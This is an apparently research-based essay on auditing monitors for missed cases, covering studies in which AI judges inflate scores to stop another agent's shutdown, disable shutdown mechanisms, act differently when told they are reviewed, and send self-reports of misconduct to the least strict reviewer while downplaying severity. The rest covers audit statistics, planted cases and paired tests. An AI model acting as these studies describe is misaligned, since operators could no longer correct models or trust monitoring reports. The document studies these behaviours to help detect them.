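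If the judges were trying to protect the judged model, the threat of permanent removal should have made them most lenient, but the threat of retraining had a slightly larger effect. They were also more lenient when the model faced no threat. They could have been helping it win a wider release, but a simpler explanation is that any mention of high stakes biased their judgement, making them on average a little more reluctant to condemn an answer.

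Gupta and colleagues also searched 4,560 records of the DeepSeek-R1 model's reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning will not expose the bias. This may be right, but their search terms included everyday words such as "consequence" and "production", which ought to turn up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. A count of exactly zero may mean the search was faulty.

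### When an accurate score means shutdown

The best evidence for a protective goal comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). Potter and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, tasks in which doing the job properly would lead to another AI agent's shutdown. Inflating the other agent's scores is the most relevant to monitors of the several ways of resisting shutdown that the study covers.

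The supplement to the team's follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the scenarios. In one, a fictional company called OpenBrain asks the model to mark another agent's answers to 20 questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The company states in a policy document that it will shut down any agent that averages below 80%, and this agent would score below that if marked accurately. In another, the model grades the agent's financial results from A to C. The accounts show losses, which call for a C, and an agent that gets a C will be shut down.

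The model learns, for example from a memory file, how it and the agent got on in 47 rounds of cooperation games, but nobody asks it to protect the agent. The file gives a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, depending on the version of the experiment.

To separate protection from ordinary marking errors, the researchers also ran the tasks without mentioning a shutdown policy. They then subtracted the share of runs with an inflated score in this version from the share under the policy. For example, if a model passed the failing agent in 40% of runs with the policy and 25% without it, the difference would be 15 percentage points. This removes the general leniency that *OSReward* found, because that leniency would appear in both versions.

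All eight models in the study protected other agents in some way, and did so more for agents with a record of cooperation. The study's headline rate of up to 99% covers all the behaviours it tested, not just score inflation. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports a rate that high for Gemini 3 Flash disabling a shutdown mechanism.

Kahn also describes what some models wrote while marking. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for accepting wrong answers and reasoned that this would lift the other agent above the shutdown line. Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner. In some cases, models marked accurately when told that the company was reviewing their work and inflated the scores when told that it was not. These patterns fit a goal better than a bias, because the models changed their scores depending on the consequences.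 However, the models told about the review were also warned that the company would retrain or replace inaccurate evaluators, so this threat may have affected their scores as much as the review did.

Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to the other agent's shutdown and called them unethical. The operator still doesn't get the evaluation, but a refusal is much easier to notice than a score of 82% that should have been 60%.

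### Is it loyalty to other AI systems?

An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of most of the results but not their size. Across the behaviours it tested, rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings, perhaps because Google had changed the model.

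The replication then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave them a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the agent. With 50 runs per condition, the test could easily miss a gap of 10 percentage points, so a small preference for AI systems is still possible. But the result is evidence against the idea that these models protect agents mainly out of loyalty to other AI systems. A general reluctance to harm colleagues would explain both cases. A monitor with that reluctance would also go easy on human fraudsters if it had worked with them and knew its report would get them fired.

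### Artificial scenarios and role-play

OpenBrain is fictional, the scenario supplies the friendship between the agents, and the model has to read a document to learn the shutdown rule. A model trained on many stories about loyal machines may just be continuing one. Kahn reports that Potter and colleagues list role-play among the possible explanations, along with patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a genuine motive to preserve other models. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that the team does not know which is right.

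Song replies to this objection that the practical consequences are the same whatever the cause. That is true of any single inflated score, but it is less convincing about how often scores will be inflated. A model that is acting out a story needs context that suggests the story, such as a memory file about a trusted friend, and most monitoring jobs don't include that kind of context.

Kahn also describes Google DeepMind research on earlier experiments in which models used blackmail to avoid their own shutdown. The blackmail almost disappeared when the prompts stopped stressing the importance of achieving the goal. Song replied that the peer-preservation prompts contained no such language. They did contain a long passage instructing the model to plan carefully, keep using its tools until it had finished and not wait for permission, which might encourage a model to act without approval.

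The follow-up paper includes tests aimed at these objections. The team removed that passage, replaced OpenBrain with the real names of the models' developers, and swapped the cooperation games for friendly conversations about weather, travel and languages. They also paired models with agents from other companies. In the financial task, they told the model to base grades strictly on the data. They conclude overall that frontier models resist the shutdown of other models "in defiance of user instructions". That conclusion covers other behaviours as well as score inflation, so it does not show how much inflation would remain in an ordinary marking job.

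### Models that choose their own monitor

In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (October 2026), Golchin and Wetter tested whether four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, would report their own misbehaviour while they worked. They tempted the models with planted hints, answers that looked leaked, and personal details, such as a user's age, that could skew their advice. GPT-5 then read each session and decided whether it warranted a report. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that GPT-5 judged to warrant it.

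Each model could also choose who received the report. When the choice was between an AI monitor and a human one, most models chose the AI far more often. Their stated reasons were that an AI would be more efficient and that the matter was minor. Golchin and Wetter also offered a choice between an AI monitor and three human ones, labelled junior, senior and lead, with otherwise identical descriptions. Most reports went to the AI or the junior human. The senior human received far fewer, and the lead almost none. These results come from versions of the test that required or rewarded reporting, because the version that made reporting optional produced too few reports to analyse.

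Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models pick whichever monitor they perceive as least strict. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment never told the models how strict each monitor was. The same choices could reflect consideration for a senior reviewer's time, just as a considerate employee would take a minor matter to a junior colleague rather than the boss. Golchin and Wetter dismiss the models' efficiency explanations as invented because the monitor descriptions did not mention efficiency, but a model could infer from the title alone that a lead reviewer's time is valuable.

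The models badly understated how serious their conduct was. GPT-5 rated 478 of the reported cases as medium or high in severity, and the models described 474 of those as low. The models did report such cases but labelled them as trivial, which is slightly different from Golchin and Wetter's claim that models never report severe misbehaviour.

Self-attribution bias could produce this result even if the models had no goal of avoiding scrutiny. They rated their own conduct in the same conversation where it occurred, the setup in which Khullar and colleagues' monitors were most lenient. A model that sincerely misjudges a serious lapse as trivial has an innocent reason to send it to the junior reviewer. To test for a goal of avoiding scrutiny, researchers could tell the models how strict each reviewer is, make all reviewers equally available, and supply the severity rating from a fresh context.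 If a model still chose the most lenient reviewer for its worst conduct, an innocent explanation would be much less plausible.

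## How can missed cases be counted when nobody reviewed them?

All of a monitor's misses are among the cases it did not flag, whether the cause was a strict threshold, its training or leniency towards an actor. The most direct way to count them is to have people review a random sample of unflagged cases and scale up the result. But misses are usually rare among unflagged cases, so a small sample can easily contain none even when the monitor overlooks most of what it should catch.

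### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 1,000,000 cases and reviewers confirm 300 of those flags. An auditor then reviews a random 3,000 of the 999,000 unflagged cases and finds no misses.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a rule for results like this, because some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. Under this "rule of three", if an event has not happened in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n. The rule works because, if a share p of the unflagged cases are misses, the chance that n random ones include none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

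With 3,000 reviews, the upper limit is 0.1% of the 999,000 unflagged cases, or 999 misses. The monitor may therefore have caught as few as 300 of 1,299 bad cases (23%), or it may have missed none.

The figure of 999 is a limit, not an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits in later calculations to be conservative may backfire. They recommend combining the sample with whatever else the analyst knows. In the earlier million-case example, the looser monitor missed 100 cases and the stricter one missed 500. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged cases would contain no missed cases about 74% of the time with the looser monitor and 22% with the stricter one. Finding none therefore favours the looser monitor by about three to one, which is useful evidence but far from proof.

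To show with 95% confidence that the monitor flagging 1,000 cases catches at least 90% of bad ones, the auditor would need far more reviews, about 90,000 without a miss. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate that if 0.1% of unflagged cases are misses, measuring that rate to within 20% of its true value takes about 96,000 random reviews. At $50 a review, that would cost $4.8 million, so operators can fairly object to simple random audits of this precision.

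A much smaller audit is enough when misses are common. Wei and colleagues built a crude keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. It was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments, and 4.1% of the comments it let through were toxic. Reviewing a random sample of about 2,200 of the comments it let through would have been enough to estimate that it caught between 29% and 38% of the toxic ones.

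These calculations assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly count one harmless case in 1,000 as a miss, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three false misses, which scale up to about 1,000 misses that never happened. Having a second person check each apparent miss can fix this, and it takes little work because there are so few. It's harder to correct for misses that reviewers fail to recognise. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a study of cadavers in which biopsies, the usual check for prostate cancer, found only 36–53% of the cancers present. If reviewers recognise only half the misses in the sample, the estimate has to be doubled. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) extends random sampling to tests that make both kinds of error.

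### Sampling where misses are more likely

An auditor can learn more from 3,000 reviews by using the monitor's scores. Stratified sampling divides the unflagged cases into score bands and takes a separate random sample from each. In the example below, the auditor reviews 1,000 cases from each of three bands, so a case just below the threshold is 100 times as likely to be reviewed as one in the lowest band.

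| Band of unflagged cases | Cases | Reviewed | Misses found | Cases each review represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 9 | 450 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 90 | 180 |
| Lowest scores | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

The estimate is 630 misses, which gives the monitor a hit rate of 300/930, or 32%. Without the weights in the fifth column, the auditor would extrapolate directly from 52 misses in 3,000 reviews and wrongly conclude that the monitor had missed about 17,300 cases.

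If the true shares of misses in the three bands are 5%, 0.2% and 0.005%, this design's estimate is typically off by about 245 misses. An estimate from 3,000 simple random reviews is typically off by about 475, and it would take about 11,000 such reviews to match the banded design's accuracy.

Gains are similar on real data. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also divides cases into bands, but within each band it picks the cases most likely to be errors more often and gives them less weight. The method was tested on 342,035 cases from a working system with an error rate of 0.44%, counting errors of either kind. With 500 reviews, it was about six times as efficient as random sampling, meaning it needed about a sixth as many reviews for the same precision. With 2,500, it was four to five times as efficient.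 The gains depend on the scores. On a small breast-cancer dataset, picking cases by a poorly matched score without bands did slightly worse than random sampling.

Wei and colleagues used a separate language model to sort Reddit comments into eight bands, then reviewed 50 from each band for personal attacks. People made every final judgment, so a poor sorting model could make the estimate less precise but could not bias it. They estimated that moderators had removed at most about 10% of personal attacks in a politics forum and 84% in a legal-advice forum. These are upper limits because they assume that every removed comment was an attack. The published margins of error look too narrow. From 400 reviews, Wei and colleagues report that 7% of visible politics comments were attacks, plus or minus 0.6 percentage points, but they also calculate that even a much looser margin, 20% of the estimate,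 would take 1,033 reviews. A margin of about two points is more realistic. It would put the upper limit for the politics forum between roughly 8% and 14%, still far below the legal-advice forum's 84%.

The lowest band is the weak point of such designs. Finding no misses in 1,000 reviews is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 0.3%, or 2,700 misses across 900,000 cases, which is a looser limit than the simple random sample gives. The banded design is better only if misses cluster near the threshold, and with a lenient monitor they may not. If a monitor gives a favoured actor's cases very low scores, its misses fall in the band the auditor samples most thinly. An auditor who suspects leniency should form the bands with a different model's scores and put more of the reviews in the lowest band.

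### Yields on either side of the threshold

A banded audit also helps show whether the threshold is in the right place. In the example, 30% of alerts were correct, and 5% of the cases just below the threshold were misses. Reviewing that whole band would take 20 reviews for each miss found, and 19 of those would be of harmless cases. This is worthwhile if missing a bad case is at least 19 times as bad as reviewing a harmless one.

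If 30% of the cases in the band below the threshold had also turned out to be bad, the operator would have a hard time defending the threshold. It already reviews alerts that are correct 30% of the time on average, so it has no obvious reason to ignore cases that are just as likely to be bad. U.S. Bank and Merrill Lynch both got this kind of warning from their own tests.

The right benchmark for the yield of cases near the threshold is the yield of the average alert, or the break-even probability from the cost rule. Comparing cases just below the threshold with cases just above it is misleading, because cases that score 19.9 and 20.1 are nearly identical and should have nearly the same yield wherever the threshold is.

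A high yield below the threshold can also have an innocent explanation if many of the missed cases matter less. Doctors traditionally treated a blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) above 4.0 nanograms per millilitre as a reason for a biopsy. In one trial, men had biopsies at the end whatever their PSA level, and about 15% of those below 4.0 had cancer. *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer* notes that some doctors then advocated lowering the threshold to 2.5. Zepf's *Tips from Other Journals* reports the opposing argument that cancers in men with low PSA are less likely to be clinically significant and may not benefit from early detection.

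This argument works for a platform if the posts just below its threshold are mostly minor violations. It is weaker for a US bank, whose legal duty to report also covers the less serious cases.

Once an operator knows that its threshold is too strict, it has to find a better one without reviewing thousands of cases at every possible level. *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a thesis written with the Dutch bank Rabobank, compared five strategies for doing this on synthetic data. The best was bisection, which tests a level in the middle of the range, discards the half that cannot contain the right threshold and repeats. With 20 possible levels, this takes at most five rounds, or about 1,300 reviews at 264 per round. Bisection assumes that the yield falls steadily as scores fall. At Merrill the yield did not reliably do so, and on such data bisection could settle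 on the wrong level.

### Estimating the total from two searches

Capture–recapture uses two completed searches to estimate how many cases were missed. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and then count how many marked animals are in a second catch.

Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, describes a version that the mathematician George Pólya suggested in 1975 for two proofreaders. Suppose a text has e errors, and the proofreaders have chances p and q of finding each one. The first finds about a = pe errors and the second about b = qe. If they work independently, about c = pqe errors appear on both lists. Multiplying a by b and dividing by c cancels p and q, leaving:

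e ≈ ab/c

Suppose a bank's monitor finds 200 true cases of money laundering. The bank's employees find 50 on their own, including 40 that the monitor also found. The monitor caught 80% of the employees' cases, so its 200 cases are probably about 80% of the total. The estimated total is therefore 200 × 50/40, or 250. The two searches found 210 different cases between them, so both missed about 40.

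The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives a formula that reduces the bias in small samples, along with a confidence interval. For the bank, the formula gives a total of 249 cases, with a confidence interval of about 219 to 279. The number of cases missed by both searches may therefore range from about 9 to 69.

Shared blind spots are a bigger problem. Suppose the bank has another 250 cases, run through shell companies, that neither the monitor nor the employees can detect. Neither list changes, so the estimate is still 250, but the true total is 500 and the monitor has caught only 40%. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) describes the same problem in literature searches. If some papers are much harder to find than others, both searchers overestimate how complete their search was.

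The two searches can also influence each other. If an alert leads an employee to refer a customer, the overlap is too large and the estimated total too small. But employees may not bother to refer customers the monitor has already flagged. If that cut the overlap from 40 to 20 and employees still referred 50 cases, the formula would give a total of 500 instead of 250. Checking when employees made each referral, and whether they had seen the alert, would reveal some of these problems. But according to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, nobody can directly test whether two sources are independent or whether every case had the same chance of being found.

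*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because it takes an additional source to assess how far the others depend on each other. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* estimated unreported deaths in the province. The researchers found that two of their record systems were highly interdependent, so they merged the two and compared the result with church records. An AI company that runs two monitors built from the same model should probably treat them as one source too. Even three sources can't reveal a kind of case that none of them can detect, but planted cases might.

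Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, avoid dependence between the searches by making the second one a random sample. They apply the method to breast-cancer recurrences in Atlanta, using a set of validated reports as the first source and a review of 200 randomly selected patients' records as the second. The first source doesn't have to be representative, because chance alone determines who is in the second. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends choosing the sample only after the first search has closed, so that the choice cannot affect what the first search finds.

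Suppose the monitor has found 200 truly bad cases among 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 contains 20 of those and 5 bad cases that the monitor missed. Pólya's formula gives a total of 200 × 25/20, or 250. Doerfler and colleagues instead start with the 200 known cases and scale up only the new ones. The sample covers 980 of the 9,800 remaining cases, so the 5 misses represent about 50, and the total is again 250. This is essentially the random audit described earlier, so reviewers must again read many harmless cases, and they still need to be able to recognise the bad ones.

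### Setting the threshold to limit misses

An operator can also choose an acceptable miss rate and then find the threshold that meets it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this for monitors that read a language model's answer as it appears. A second model scores the answer's safety at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below the threshold. Because the score measures safety rather than suspicion, a higher threshold means more alarms, not fewer.

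To choose the threshold, the operator needs a calibration set, which is a collection of cases with known answers. If the set contains n bad cases and a given threshold misses m of them, the threshold is acceptable when:

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the target miss rate

With 99 known bad cases and a target of 5%, the threshold may miss up to four. The operator picks the least sensitive threshold that meets this limit, to reduce false alarms. The formula adds 1 to the number of misses because the monitor might miss the next bad case. With fewer than 19 known bad cases, the formula cannot support a 5% target even if the monitor catches them all.

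This guarantee holds on average over many calibration sets, so an operator with an unlucky set may exceed the target. Schirmer and colleagues also give a stricter version that keeps the miss rate within the target with a chosen level of confidence. For 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, an operator needs at least 59 known bad cases with none missed, which is close to what the rule of three gives.

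In tests on mathematical problems, where the "bad" cases were wrong solutions, the method kept misses at the intended level. However, strict limits on misses led to many false alarms. A monitor that cannot tell bad cases from harmless ones can still meet a 5% limit by flagging 95% of all cases. Even for the good monitor in the million-case example, lowering the miss rate from 10% to 5% would raise false alarms from 9,990 to about 25,000.

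A monitor with a better score catches more errors at the same false alarm rate. Schirmer and colleagues compared a dedicated checking model with the solving model's own confidence in each word, which needs no extra model. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, monitors using the checking model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while those using the solving model's confidence caught about half.

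The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases resemble those the monitor will see in use. Schirmer and colleagues state this assumption but do not test what happens when it is false. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of bad cases that resemble the calibration set and 60% of cases involving a new kind of fraud. If the new fraud makes up 20% of real bad cases and the rest resemble the calibration set, the monitor misses 16% overall, even though the calibration was done correctly.

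The selective labels problem makes the assumption especially doubtful when the known bad cases come from the monitor's own alerts. All of them scored above the old threshold, so calibration will show no misses at that threshold, however many bad cases scored below it. An operator can avoid this by calibrating on bad cases from random audits, weighted as they were in the audit. Complaints are a poorer source of missed cases because they mostly concern crimes that victims notice. Criminals also change their methods, so the operator has to keep auditing and recalibrate when the miss rate drifts.

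### Signs in the alert records

Alert records take less work to examine than unflagged cases, but they are weaker evidence. Wei and colleagues note that when a platform removes more hate speech, the cause may be more hate speech, more moderation or a new policy. A change in the number of alerts can likewise have several causes. The patterns below follow from how caps, thresholds and targets work. Each is a reason to investigate, but not enough to accuse a monitor of under-reporting.

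If the number of alerts rises and falls with the number of investigators, the operator may be adjusting its monitoring to fit its staff. It may also be hiring because it expects more alerts, or the business may be growing and adding both. The lowest score that received an alert each month helps to separate these explanations. With a fixed threshold, this score stays roughly constant while the number of alerts varies, and a cap on alerts does the reverse. Chance alone should make a monthly count of about 1,000 alerts vary by around 30, so a count that barely changes for a year is suspicious in itself. Unplanned absences provide another test. If several investigators resign in March and the system generates fewer alerts in April on the same volume of transactions, hiring in anticipation cannot explain the drop.

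**Scores may bunch just under the threshold.** An unusual pile of cases at 19 points when the threshold is 20 could mean that someone has adjusted the scores, or that training has taught the model to keep scores below the threshold. Customers may also cause the pile. Vis describes criminals who split large sums into transfers just below a publicly known limit, and honest customers may keep payments under a limit to avoid paperwork. In that case the monitor's scores are accurate, although the rule may need changing. To check whether the scoring has changed, an auditor can run the same cases through an older, unaltered version of the monitor. If the pile disappears, the scoring has changed. If it remains, the auditor can look for a matching pile in the payments, such as many transfers of €9,900. Rounding and simple scoring rules can also produce a pile, but that pile should stay at 19 points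 when the operator moves the threshold to 15.

**A sudden fall after a new target.** If managers set a target in June of halving alerts and the number halves in July, staff may have just raised the threshold, or they may have improved the monitor or merged duplicate alerts, as the target intended. An auditor can rerun the June version on July's cases and review a random sample of those that only the June version flags. Because both versions run on the same cases, a fall in crime can't explain the difference. Suppose the June version flags 1,000 cases and the new version keeps 500 of them. If 1% of the dropped cases are bad, the operator has missed about five real cases and saved 500 reviews. If 20% are bad, it has missed about 100.

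**Losses at each stage of review.** Vis divides a bank's process into an alert stage with simple checks, a case stage with experienced analysts and a final decision on whether to report. A bank might turn 10,000 alerts into 500 cases and 100 reports. The first stage exists to clear away harmless alerts, so closing 95% of them doesn't by itself show that it makes many mistakes. To check, the bank can give new reviewers a random sample of closed files from each stage, mixed with files that went forward, without revealing the original decisions. Suppose the new reviewers would have reported 2% of the alerts closed at the first stage and 10% of the cases closed at the second. The first stage would have lost about 190 reports from 9,500 closed alerts, and the second about 40 from 400 closed cases. The first stage loses more reports despite its lower error rate because it closes far more files.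 In total, only 100 of the 330 alerts that deserved a report led to one.

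## How can planted cases and paired tests show that a monitor is holding back?

Random audits take many reviews because most unflagged cases are harmless. An operator can avoid this by planting its own bad cases among the real ones. If it plants 500 and the monitor flags 430, the hit rate on planted cases is 86%, give or take three percentage points. The method is useful only if the monitor treats planted cases as it treats real ones.

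### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software added the item. If it did, the screener checks the X-ray again without the item; otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

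Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The images vary in difficulty, so a screener has to see about 100 of them before their score can be compared even roughly with colleagues' scores. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, require more images.

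Buser and colleagues also analyzed nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than for planted images. Planted images are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats get through.

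The hit rate on planted images rose over the four years, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images. The system also produced no usable figures on false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have scored 100%. Some systems show complete stored images of bags instead, which lets airports include harmless bags and count false alarms.

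Some planted images look artificial, for example because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found such flaws in about one image in six. They estimate that removing the flaws would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Visible flaws therefore probably explain little of the gap between planted images and covert tests.

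### Why rare threats are easier to miss

A test can also mislead by making bad cases too common. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes 2005 experiments by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images designed to resemble X-rays. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1–2% did. They also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare, which suggests that they had adopted a stricter criterion for reporting one. Some of the misses were probably hasty keypresses, because people catch many such mistakes when they can correct their last answer.

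Hasty keypresses are less likely to explain the results of *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one sitting, so half the cases they saw had cancer.

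| Setting | Cancers missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Laboratory, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

A hospital that relied on the laboratory test would have expected to miss 12% of cancers but would have missed 30%. Most of the difference looks like a change in criterion, and with only 50 cancers the change in d′ may be chance. In the laboratory, at least one of the six radiologists found each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and all six found seven of them, so the radiologists could see the missed cancers. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

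It is often reasonable for a monitor to require more evidence before flagging rare events. Suppose a suspicious pattern is four times as common in bad cases as in harmless ones. If half of all cases are bad, a case with the pattern has an 80% chance of being bad. If 1% are bad, the chance is about 4%. A monitor that estimates probabilities correctly should flag the case more readily when half of all cases are bad, so a test with that proportion can't show how the monitor behaves when bad cases are rare.

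How often each type of threat appears matters, as well as how often threats appear overall. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A good average score can therefore hide poor detection of the rarest threats.

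An AI monitor that judges each case in a fresh conversation has no memory of how rare bad cases have been, so it may not behave like the radiologists. But it can pick up an expected base rate from its training, its prompt or reading cases in batches. The people who review its alerts are open to the same effect as other human observers.

Planting cases can also change the performance it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report experiments in which planted targets made students better at spotting rare real ones. The improvement was mostly limited to real targets that resembled the planted ones. If a bank plants only card fraud, its reviewers may get better at finding card fraud but still miss money laundering.

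### Planting cases for an AI monitor

The easiest way to make a realistic planted case is to take a confirmed bad case and change the names, dates and amounts. But confirmed cases mostly come from the monitor's own alerts, so a test built from them will be too easy. Evans and colleagues partly avoided this by including mammograms that radiologists had originally passed as normal, although the cancer was visible in hindsight. An operator can likewise include misses found in random audits. AI companies can also have a model write transcripts, but these may look different from real ones.

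Where a planted case enters the system determines what the test covers. Threat image projection tests only how well a screener reads X-rays, whereas a covert test can also cover bag searches and pat-downs. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of planted cases, automatic triage keeps 80% of those alerts, and reviewers escalate 70% of the rest. A test of the monitor alone gives a hit rate of 90%, but reviewers escalate only about half of the planted cases.

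U.S. Bank's monitoring software never received the bank's Western Union transfers. A planted transfer at a branch would have revealed this gap, but a test case loaded straight into the software would not have. To test every stage, the operator should hide the fact that a case is planted until the last moment. In the mammogram study, radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to enter a final abnormal report. A bank could likewise stop a planted case just before anyone files a suspicious activity report on the fictitious customer.

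Planted cases should also stay out of the monitor's training data. Otherwise its score may rise because it has learned the test cases, as may have happened with the airport screeners. If the operator caps alerts, as U.S. Bank did, alerts on planted cases shouldn't count towards the cap, because they can take the place of real ones.

### Can a monitor tell that a case is planted?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 AI models 746 transcripts, some from tests of AI systems and some from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Among the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each company's newest outscored its older ones.

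The models read finished transcripts, much as a monitor does, but Li and colleagues asked them directly whether each transcript came from a test. A monitor at work isn't asked that, so the researchers treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

Suppose a monitor distinguishes tests from real cases with a score of 0.89 and misclassifies 10% of real cases as tests. Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, it correctly classifies about 67% of planted cases as tests. If it flags 95% of the bad cases it classifies as tests and 50% of the rest, it will flag about 80% of planted bad cases but about 55% of real ones.

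A transcript's style may reveal that a case is planted. Li and colleagues found that every model rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Differences between Claude transcripts and those from GPT and Gemini models remained even after another model rewrote up to nine of the final messages. An operator should therefore take planted transcripts from the same model that the monitored agents use.

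Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Even so, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

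An operator with access to a model's internals can check whether it recognises a test without asking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then made it behave in tests as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity. If a similar adjustment lowered a monitor's hit rate on planted cases without reducing its ability on ordinary tasks, the original hit rate probably overstated its performance in real use.

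### The paired test

A planted case shows whether the monitor flags something, but a miss does not show why. In a paired test, the operator gives the monitor the same case twice, changing only a detail that should not affect the decision. The operator could change who performed the action, label the customer as a valued client, or add a sentence saying that alerts are unwelcome. The monitor judges each version in a fresh conversation, so the first verdict can't influence the second.

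Suppose an operator runs a monitor on the same 500 planted bad cases twice, once with neutral instructions and once with an added sentence saying that managers are unhappy about the number of alerts.

| | Flagged under pressure | Not flagged under pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged under neutral instructions | 340 | 90 | 430 |
| Not flagged under neutral instructions | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 350 | 150 | 500 |

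The hit rate falls from 86% to 70%. Models often give different answers to the same question, so some verdicts would change anyway. But if the added sentence had no effect, a case would be as likely to lose its flag as to gain one, and the 100 changed verdicts would split about 50–50. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that:

(90 − 10)² / (90 + 10) = 64

If the sentence had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, so a value of 64 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the drop matters more to the operator, and its 95% confidence interval is about 12 to 20 percentage points. With two separate sets of 500 cases and the same hit rates, the interval would have been about 11 to 21 points, and one set might also have been harder than the other.

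### What else could explain the difference?

McNemar's test rules out random variation, but a difference in verdicts might still come from the wording itself rather than the pressure it expresses. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had AI judges decide whether agents had broken a safety policy. They first ran identical prompts several times to measure how often verdicts changed by chance. They then rewrote the policy without altering its meaning, for example by moving its exceptions to the front. These rewrites changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than identical reruns did.

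In the 500-case example, 9.1% is about 45 cases. If they all changed in the same direction, they would account for more than half of the net loss of 80. An operator should also test a neutral sentence of similar length, such as one about which office handles alerts, and word the pressure in several ways. The problem may be smaller with stronger models. Weng and colleagues found no extra changes from equivalent rewrites with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge they tested.

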